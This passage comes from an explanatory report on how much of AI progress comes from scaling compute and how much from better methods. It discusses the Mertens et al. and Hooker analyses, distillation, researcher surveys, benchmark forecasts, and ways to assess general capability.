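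The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes prefers the second explanation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He relies on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Ho and colleagues' method would count that growth as algorithmic progress even if nobody had improved the algorithm. Setting aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018.

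AI companies could largely avoid this problem by comparing each new method with the one it replaces. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that they measure progress this way every few months and asks them to publish the data.

### What raised the top scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether the leading companies owed their success to compute or to private techniques. Their main measure was the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, adjusted so that random guessing gives zero. They fitted this formula:

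ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, so the formula can add contributions without predicting a score above 100%. The period term captures methods the whole field shares. The developer term captures anything that makes one company's models consistently better for their compute, which could be private data, engineering skill or a good teacher model. The remainder is specific to each model.

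Using ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Shared methods improved enough between early 2023 and late 2024 to match a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. A model that starts with a score of 15% has log-odds of ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73, and the formula gives these results:

| Change | Added log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods improve, worth 7.5× the compute | 0.79 × 0.88 = 0.69 | 26% |
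| Compute grows 5,000× | 0.79 × 3.70 = 2.92 | 77% |
| Both | 3.61 | 87% |

The best model in the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared methods and 0.3 to the difference between the companies. The remaining effect was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 performed poorly for its compute by OpenAI's standards. Compute alone more than explains the rise. They also conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of the performance of frontier models.

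Compute explains much less of the variation among ordinary models. Across all 809 models, it accounts for 32% of the differences in log-odds, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

The study also tracked the least compute a major developer's model needed to score at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 took 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later needed only 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Shared methods and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

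### How reliable is the frontier estimate?

Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the size of their models, so Mertens and colleagues took the compute of 16 models from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, looks too high. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could train a model with about this much compute in 2026, using 400,000 to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the true figure is a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still the largest in the formula.

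When the team repeated the analysis without the estimated figures, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%. They attribute 1.5 in log-odds to compute and 0.7 to shared methods. The published contributions don't add up to the printed total, so only their rough order is informative.

Even that order is doubtful. The compute listed for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, appears to count all 671 billion parameters, although this mixture-of-experts model uses only about 37 billion on each token. Counting only those gives about 10^24.5 FLOP, four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With the same coefficient, compute then contributes only about 0.5, less than shared methods do. Correcting this one figure makes the second analysis much less reassuring, though it doesn't overturn the general finding.

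The benefit of compute also seems to be smaller for large models. Mertens and colleagues fitted the formula separately to the larger half of the major developers' models, 61 in all. For these models, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.47 instead of 0.79, and the improvement in shared methods was equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5. Compute still matters more than shared methods, but by a much smaller margin. On these figures, 5,000 times the compute would raise a score from 15% to 50%, while better shared methods would raise it to 28%.

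The 7.5-fold gain shouldn't be read as a yearly rate either, because the estimated gain was already that large in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and didn't grow afterwards. Many of the 809 models are also fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so they provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would. Mertens and colleagues found the training data for 211 base models, which underlie 770 entries on the leaderboard they used.

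Results were similar on MATH Level 5, a mathematics benchmark. Compute explained 73% to 75% of frontier performance, and the gain from shared methods was 11-fold. But both tests consist of exam questions, and the data end in March 2025. The team excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used for reasoning. With those models included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though training compute remained the largest factor.

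### Small models that beat older large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws a different conclusion from the same period. According to DAIR.AI's summary of her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters.

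Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, supports this with two years of scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face. More and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. Mertens and colleagues took most of their data from the same leaderboard, so they and Hooker disagree mainly about how to interpret the data.

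Parameter counts exaggerate the difference between these models. Falcon 180B has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B. Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama-3 8B and about 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon 180B. The smaller model therefore used roughly a fifth of the compute, which is still a real improvement in efficiency.

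The leaderboard comparison also compares the best small model with every large one, including poorly trained ones. It shows that size doesn't guarantee quality. The frontier claim is that the best general performance rises only with scale, and to challenge it, a small model would have to beat the best large model of its time.

Hooker's evidence and Mertens and colleagues' are therefore compatible. Better methods reduce the compute needed to match a level of performance that someone has already reached, while the highest scores have mostly gone to developers who also used far more compute. The same thing happened before language models. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats, and a paper a year later that solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs but didn't extend the result.

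Her strongest argument is that developers choose scale because proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing a new technique and fits easily into a company's quarterly plans. If she's right, compute explains so much of the frontier partly because companies increased it so much. A statistical study can attribute progress only to factors that changed. If developers had increased compute only 7.5-fold over the same period, shared methods would have accounted for as much of the progress as compute.

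In *‘Firms need to move to adaptive, energy-efficient AI models’* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Hooker went further and said that the transformer is saturated, because companies no longer triple or quadruple performance by adding compute. But companies shouldn't expect gains that large, since by Mertens and colleagues' main coefficient, tripling the compute raises a score from 50% to about 59%. General models also improved greatly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a saturated design.

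Hooker has a commercial interest in the question. Her company, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million in February 2026 to develop more efficient training methods, according to Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026). The companies that sell the largest models have an even greater interest in the conclusion that scaling is necessary.

### How small models depend on large ones

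The training compute counted for a small model can leave out most of the compute used to produce it. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, which set the 50-fold reduction in Mertens and colleagues' study, by removing parts of a model with 15 billion parameters and then using the original to retrain what was left on about 94 billion tokens. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP matches the retraining alone. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Flan-UL2, so the reduction disappears when the original is included.

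This retraining is a form of distillation. In ordinary training, a language model sees only the word that actually came next. If a text reads "the soup was too salty", the model learns to make "salty" more likely in that position. In distillation, the teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 60% for "hot", 30% for "salty" and 10% for "thick". The student then adjusts its own probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

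L = −Σ p_teacher(word) × log p_student(word)

where the sum covers all the words the model can produce. Each position in the text therefore teaches the student about many words at once. If the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, the teacher can simply write answers for the student to train on.

Byrnes thinks distillation is the main reason small models keep improving. He cites an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. In his account, developers train ever better frontier models and distil them into small ones, which then reach performance that once required a large model. Better methods for small models would produce the same improvement, and Byrnes offers no measurement that separates the two. But if he's right, the threefold annual fall depends partly on someone continuing to train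 larger models.

The importance of this for the catch-up claim, that reproducing a capability takes the original scale, depends on how many students share a teacher. Suppose making a teacher takes 1,000 units of compute and making each student takes one. A developer who makes a single student uses 1,001 units in total. Making 100 students uses 1,100 units, or 11 per student.

Byrnes also offers a comparison that depends less on distillation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small models, reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours on eight H100 processors, for $73. That is about 600 times cheaper after seven years. Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

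| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Getting more out of the same chips | 2.5× |

He presents these factors as a plausible story and hasn't tested them. On his figures, only better data and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, together by a factor of 40. That halves the compute needed about every 16 months, half the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. In experiments with small models, Patel and Han also found a larger gain from data than from training recipes.

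The last factor in the table, improvements in how software uses the hardware, is disputed. An earlier version of the post put it at up to 20-fold. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to that version, points out that large training runs since 2019 have used 30% to 55% of their chips' top speed, which leaves room for less than a twofold gain. Byrnes still thinks a larger gain is possible compared with a very crude first attempt, but he agrees that such improvements have a ceiling.

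Byrnes raises a related problem with the claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress may now be worth about 4× a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their speed it can use drops from 60% to 40% because communication between chips slows them down. If its engineers restore the 60%, they have made a 1.5-fold improvement, but counting both this and the additional chips would count the same progress twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes such cases, though he notes that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

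### How far behind are open models?

Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in Mertens and colleagues' data, at 73.2%. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%. The difference is 0.70 in log-odds, which by their formula is equivalent to about eight times the compute. Shared methods took more than a year to produce a similar gain.

Mertens and colleagues expect developers without the most compute to fall behind at the frontier, and they expect the efficiency gains to spread more slowly than people often assume because some techniques are private. DeepSeek's result partly contradicts this. If its training took about 10^24.5 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 took even a tenth of the compute the study estimates, OpenAI used over 100 times as much compute for an advantage equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute. Efficient methods, good data or learning from other companies' models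 could each have narrowed the gap.

A small lag may hardly matter to users, but it matters for the claim about the frontier, because a developer that catches up with last year's best model hasn't shown that it could have produced the next one.

### The frontier since GPT-4.5

GPT-5 doesn't fit easily into these studies. Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so in Mertens and colleagues' formula, its improvement over GPT-4.5 has to come from shared methods, OpenAI's own techniques or the remainder. But OpenAI had also spent more compute in places the formula doesn't include.

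In reasoning training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training program makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and doesn't require example answers to imitate. Reasoning training takes additional compute, mostly to generate the attempts.

Compute can also be spent on producing the answer. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token spends about 10¹⁴ operations on a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 20,000 tokens, it spends 4 × 10¹⁵, or 40 times as much. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it reported that accuracy rose with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the time the model spent thinking. Neither requires more parameters, and a company can increase either while making its main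 training run smaller.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) observes that the industry has kept talking about scaling while changing what it scales, from parameters and data to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Scaling laws are well established only for how a model's loss changes when it is trained on more of the same kind of text. Without a similar law for reinforcement learning, we can't easily tell whether a company found a better way to train reasoning or simply did more training.

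The resources available for both kinds of scaling have continued to grow. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates the growth in a frontier training system's raw compute at about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a November 2026 finding that agentic inference capacity, roughly the capacity to run AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 presumably came from models that need less compute or software that uses it more efficiently.

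These figures describe what companies could spend. The gains of 2026 might have come from any combination of larger training runs, more reasoning training, longer answers and better data, and companies rarely publish enough to separate these causes. Hooker predicted in February 2026 that no frontier laboratory would quadruple the size of its model within a year, but outsiders can't check this while parameter counts remain secret. Mertens and colleagues write that researchers will be able to extend the analysis to reasoning models once data on the compute these models use to answer become available. Until then, studies that count only training compute will tend to attribute to better methods some of the gains from extra reasoning.

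## Surveys and forecasts

Surveys can cover methods nobody has tried yet, whereas studies of released models cover only the methods developers chose to use. But survey answers are opinions, and their value as evidence about AI depends on how often the respondents turn out to be right.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. Respondents said whether they agreed that, given the compute and data "that could come to exist this century", scaling up "established existing techniques" would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

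Only 17% agreed, including those who agreed weakly. Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and the average guess was 47%. No other question had such a large gap between guess and result. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models didn't reflect what the field thought. Part of the gap could also come from uncertainty, because respondents picked one of five ranges and anyone with no idea would reasonably have picked the middle one, 40% to 60%.

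The results cover 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 73% worked in academia, and academics' views can differ a lot from those of industry researchers. For example, 82% of the academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of those in industry. The survey over-represented the United States, and 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter. Still, the sample would have to be extremely unrepresentative for the 17% it found to be a majority in the field as a whole.

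The statement's wording matters more. It covers any important problem, so someone who expected scaling to solve nine out of ten of them should have disagreed. It was also limited to techniques established by 2022, which arguably excludes the reasoning training that companies introduced later. The strong models of 2026 therefore don't prove the other 83% wrong.

In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Since 83% rejected the statement about scaling, at least 40% must have rejected it but still considered large-scale modelling a significant step towards AGI. Yet over 72% thought the field focused too much on scale.

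### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for its panel report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025).

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI, which includes robotics. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% figure covers only the people who chose to answer them. If 40% of respondents did, the doubters would number about 144, or 30% of the whole sample, and the survey would not have recorded what most of the others thought.

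Some news coverage overstated the result. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed its headline claim to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, but the panel had 24 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. A researcher can also doubt that scaling will be enough without thinking the field is on the wrong path, since the right path might build on today's methods.

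The two surveys polled different people about different goals, and "current approaches" meant something different in 2025, so the difference between 17% and 24% is not evidence that support for scaling rose.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results:

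| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam-like questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a classifier) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025. The actual MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of their probability distributions.

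However, the size of the MATH error depends on the forecasts' deadline. Google happened to announce the record, set by its language model Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier.

Steinhardt also paid a separate group of forecasters, Samotsvety, to predict the MATH record for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had thought a lower score in 2026 about three times as likely as a higher one. Steinhardt suspects that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants. He had considered the contest's MATH forecasts aggressive, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. But he had no recorded predictions from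 other researchers to test his suspicion.

These errors show that progress was faster than expected, but not why. A forecaster who underestimated either scaling or new methods would have predicted low scores. Minerva was a large model, but Google had also trained it on 26 billion additional tokens of mathematical material, so its success combined scale with specialised data.

Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) tries to separate the causes of the next year's gains. On MMLU, GPT-4 set the record without fine-tuning, and he attributes the improvement mainly to scaling. On MATH, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 reached 69.6%, which he credits to a larger and better-trained model, more data, and training on step-by-step solutions. He thinks the step-by-step training added about 8 percentage points. These are rough guesses, because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4.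 The paper behind the MATH record also described a better way to choose among several answers. This added about 10 points more, but the higher score didn't count because the method's training data broke the contest's rules.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt's predictions for 2023 were close on both benchmarks. He also looked at a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, where AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The superforecasters at first gave about a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, and the best score passed that level in 2023.

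The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel called LEAP, which regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters for predictions. In 2026, the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Panellists' forecasts vary widely. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median forecasts for 2030 were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%.

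Not every group has been too cautious. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that participants in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks, although they underestimated revenue growth. Their median date for AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task was 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the LEAP experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The definitions differ, since LEAP's includes a limit on running costs, but the 20-year gap probably also reflects who chose to take part in each survey.

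In LEAP's AGI question, panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so their answers are partly predictions about other people's judgement. Such questions are easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving another question of this kind, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Sutskever, LeCun and Altman

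Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Now that models are so large, he says, it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expects new ideas to matter more, but still expects researchers to use large amounts of compute. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes him alongside other sceptics.

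In February 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). The AFP report, published by Fortune (2025), says that most academics in the field appear to agree, citing the AAAI survey. The survey's 475 respondents were volunteers, so it is weak evidence of what most academics think.

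LeCun wants to replace models that predict words or pixels with a design called JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of what will happen and ignores unimportant detail. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before on command. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to build world models, which predict the consequences of actions. The hope is that a system that can simulate an action before trying it will need much less experience. *Transformer* compares its writer, who passed a driving test after about 50 hours of practice, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes strange mistakes.

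Most of the other new companies that Transformer covers are also working on world models or on reinforcement learning, and at least one won't say what it is doing. Hooker's company, which works on more efficient training, is part of the same trend. But these alternatives may also need scale. Google DeepMind has announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", so alternatives to language models wouldn't necessarily be small.

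Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a talk at Stanford that "betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me", as reported in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. His main evidence was that an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture that people had long failed to resolve, which he takes as proof that language models can discover new knowledge. He conceded that world models matter for robotics and that language models still "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that require good judgement.

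Altman's example shows that a language model can do original mathematics, but not how much of that ability came from scale. LeCun's prediction is hard to test because companies have since added reasoning training and tools to their language models as well as scaling them up. Altman might count some of those additions as scaling, while LeCun might count them as a change of method, so both could cite the same model as evidence for their views.

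Both men also have money at stake. OpenAI needs investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing, and Fortune's report notes that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify such spending. AMI Labs needs investors to believe that language models will fall short. Academics, who made up most of the respondents in both surveys, have a professional interest too, because few of them can afford to train the largest models.

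### Enough, or necessary?

Most of these disagreements are about whether scaling is sufficient. The NLP survey used that word, the AAAI survey asked whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI, and LeCun rejects the view that "just" scaling is enough. The scaling hypothesis is also a claim about sufficiency.

Researchers who disagree about whether scale is necessary can still both be in the majority in both surveys. A researcher who thinks AGI will require a new kind of network and a hundred times more compute would join the majority, as would one who thinks a small team will build it on a few processors once someone has the right idea.

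The surveys did include questions about whether ingredients other than scale are necessary. In the NLP survey, 50% thought that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Among those who answered the AAAI questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques used to reach human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. But developers could add any of these to a very large model, so people who consider them necessary may also think that scale is necessary.

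A survey could ask whether the best general AI system could keep improving for five years if no developer increased the compute it used for training, experiments or answering questions. Anyone who answered no would endorse the claim that the frontier rises only with scale. None of the 32 agree-or-disagree statements in the NLP survey resembled this question.

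## How to judge whether an advance is a step toward general capability

People can agree about what CLIP and AlphaFold 2 do and still disagree about whether either was a step toward AGI, because they define "general" differently.

### Definitions of general AI

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises two prominent attempts to define general AI. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that separates depth (how well a system does particular tasks) from breadth (how far its competence extends across tasks). In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. They based this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and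 narrow abilities at the bottom.

The two definitions treat specialised systems differently. AlphaFold 2 has great depth and very little breadth, so it can rate highly for skill under Morris and colleagues' framework without counting as general. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition it earns almost no credit, because well-educated adults can't predict protein structures in their heads. Comparing AI with an adult gives a fixed standard, but an AI that was versatile in ways people aren't would get no credit for that versatility.

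Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but much worse at finding the longest. He therefore treats generality as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks, and thinks the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can sensibly assess.

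Definitions based on performance can also be too loose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that existing systems could trivially meet some of them.

Raji and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021. They argued that no benchmark measures generality as such. Every benchmark is a limited set of tasks that somebody chose, so a high score shows competence at those tasks but not necessarily at others. This applies to any definition of general AI once someone turns it into a test. The best available response is to use several tests that have different weaknesses.

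### Doing new tasks without new training

The most direct test is to give one trained system tasks it wasn't trained for, without changing its parameters. The tester works out what the training covered, chooses tasks outside it, and compares the system's scores with those from random guessing and from systems built for each task. This test reflects an old goal of AI. Chollet quotes a paraphrase of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

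It's hard to find tasks that are unusual for a model trained on the web. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes, outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training. CLIP classified ImageNet photographs without using ImageNet's labelled examples, but it had seen captioned pictures of most of the same things. On handwritten digits, which its training hadn't prepared it for, it did worse than one of the simplest statistical methods.

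Testers can partly check whether a model has learned a general skill by rewording the questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed a model's score. Such changes shouldn't affect a model that has learned the skill.

A capable system can also fail a test because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. GPT-3's accuracy at supplying the last word of a passage rose by 10 points when the prompt made clear that the answer should be a single word.

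### Reuse in other fields and in general systems

Testing the first transformer's abilities would not have shown how important the architecture was. Its inventors proposed it in 2017 for machine translation and, as Kearns notes, nobody foresaw that practically every language model would use it.

We can judge whether an advance is a step toward general capability by looking at what other people do with the method. One test is whether it works in unrelated fields, and how much researchers had to redesign to get it working there. Another is to look for the component inside general systems and measure what happens when someone replaces it. When Saharia and colleagues replaced Imagen's language-model text encoder with CLIP's, people liked the resulting images less on difficult prompts, so CLIP's encoder was reusable but not the best choice for Imagen.

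This test is lenient. Logistic regression passes it because it is useful in medicine, economics and image recognition, yet hardly anyone would call it a step toward AGI. A method can also spread because it's convenient or fashionable, and Branwen thinks roughly this happened when diffusion displaced GANs. The test also works mainly in hindsight. A reader of the transformer paper in 2018 would have had little evidence to apply it to.

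### Improvement with more compute and data

The first demonstration of a method usually falls far short of general capability, so it matters whether the method has room to improve. Researchers can test this by training the same design at several scales, fitting a curve to the smaller runs and checking whether a larger run falls on it, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla.

Narrow systems can pass this test too. A chess program generally plays better when it has time to examine more positions, but it doesn't get better at anything else. The curve is evidence of generality only if it covers many kinds of task, so GPT-3's average score across 42 benchmarks is better evidence than a falling loss or a rising score on a single benchmark.

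A promising method can also fail because of how researchers scale it. The MetaCLIP models hardly improved between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but they had all processed the same number of images. GANs seemed to have stopped improving before anyone had trained one on billions of images.

### Gains that go together

An advance in general capability should improve performance on many tasks at once. To look for this, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculate how strongly scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others.

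Factor analysis and a closely related method, principal component analysis, reduce a large table of scores to a few underlying quantities. The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the share of the variation it explains is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r)/K

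With eight benchmarks, the share is 12.5% if they are uncorrelated, 56% if r is 0.5 and 82.5% if r is 0.8.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 models from 21 families, using benchmarks in areas including knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. A formula fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 also predicted GPT-4's performance on complex, multi-step tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks.

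*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that language models have three separate abilities: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. This result is closer to the previous one than it seems, because principal component analysis puts as much of the variation as it can into the first component, whereas Burnell and colleagues' method divides it among several factors, which may themselves be correlated. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single component would have explained about 58% of the variation. Their model also fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few language models.

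Other studies differ widely on how much of the variation one factor explains. The first component explained about half in Epoch AI's data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%.

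Burnell and colleagues' results also show how to apply this test to a new method. Models given extra training in following instructions, called instruction tuning, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). A method with this pattern improves some abilities at the expense of others, so it isn't a straightforward gain in general capability.

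The main objection to this kind of study is that the common factor may reflect only training compute. If we tested children aged 5 to 15, their reading and arithmetic scores would be strongly correlated because older children are better at both. Something similar could happen with language models, since later models have usually been trained with more compute. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each model family. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

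Krakauer also compared only models from the same period. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later group had just four models, so the evidence is weak.

Kearns tested the objection with 4,395 models and 19 tasks. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for scale.

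That claim is stronger than the results support. More than half of the variation in the factor was unrelated to parameter count, and a correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Kearns also reports that in a statistical model that includes parameter count, the dominant factor splits into smaller ones that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a model without parameter count gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) if it allows scores to rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, so the shape of the curve seems to matter more here than size. However, parameter count is only part of training compute, and removing the effect of the number of training tokens as well might lower the correlations further.

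Even if the objection is right, the test is still useful for comparing methods at equal compute. If a new method improves a model's performance in mathematics, translation and programming without extra compute, scale can't explain the shared gain.

Gains might also go together because developers improve each ability separately, since customers want all of them. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world, as opposed to a "deep" one, where one underlying ability drives all the scores. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second component, only borderline significant, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tend to be good at carrying out computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly fits the company's priorities.

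This test doesn't apply to AlphaFold 2 or other single-function systems, because they have no scores on other tasks to compare.

### Learning new tasks from little experience

Chollet argues that skill, however broad, is not a measure of intelligence, because with unlimited data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system as skilled as they like at any given task. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a program that people designed to play chess.

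He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from those it had already met. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar game. If one plays well after ten rounds and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though both end up equally skilled. The definition is hard to apply in practice because there is no established way to measure how different a new task is, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects.

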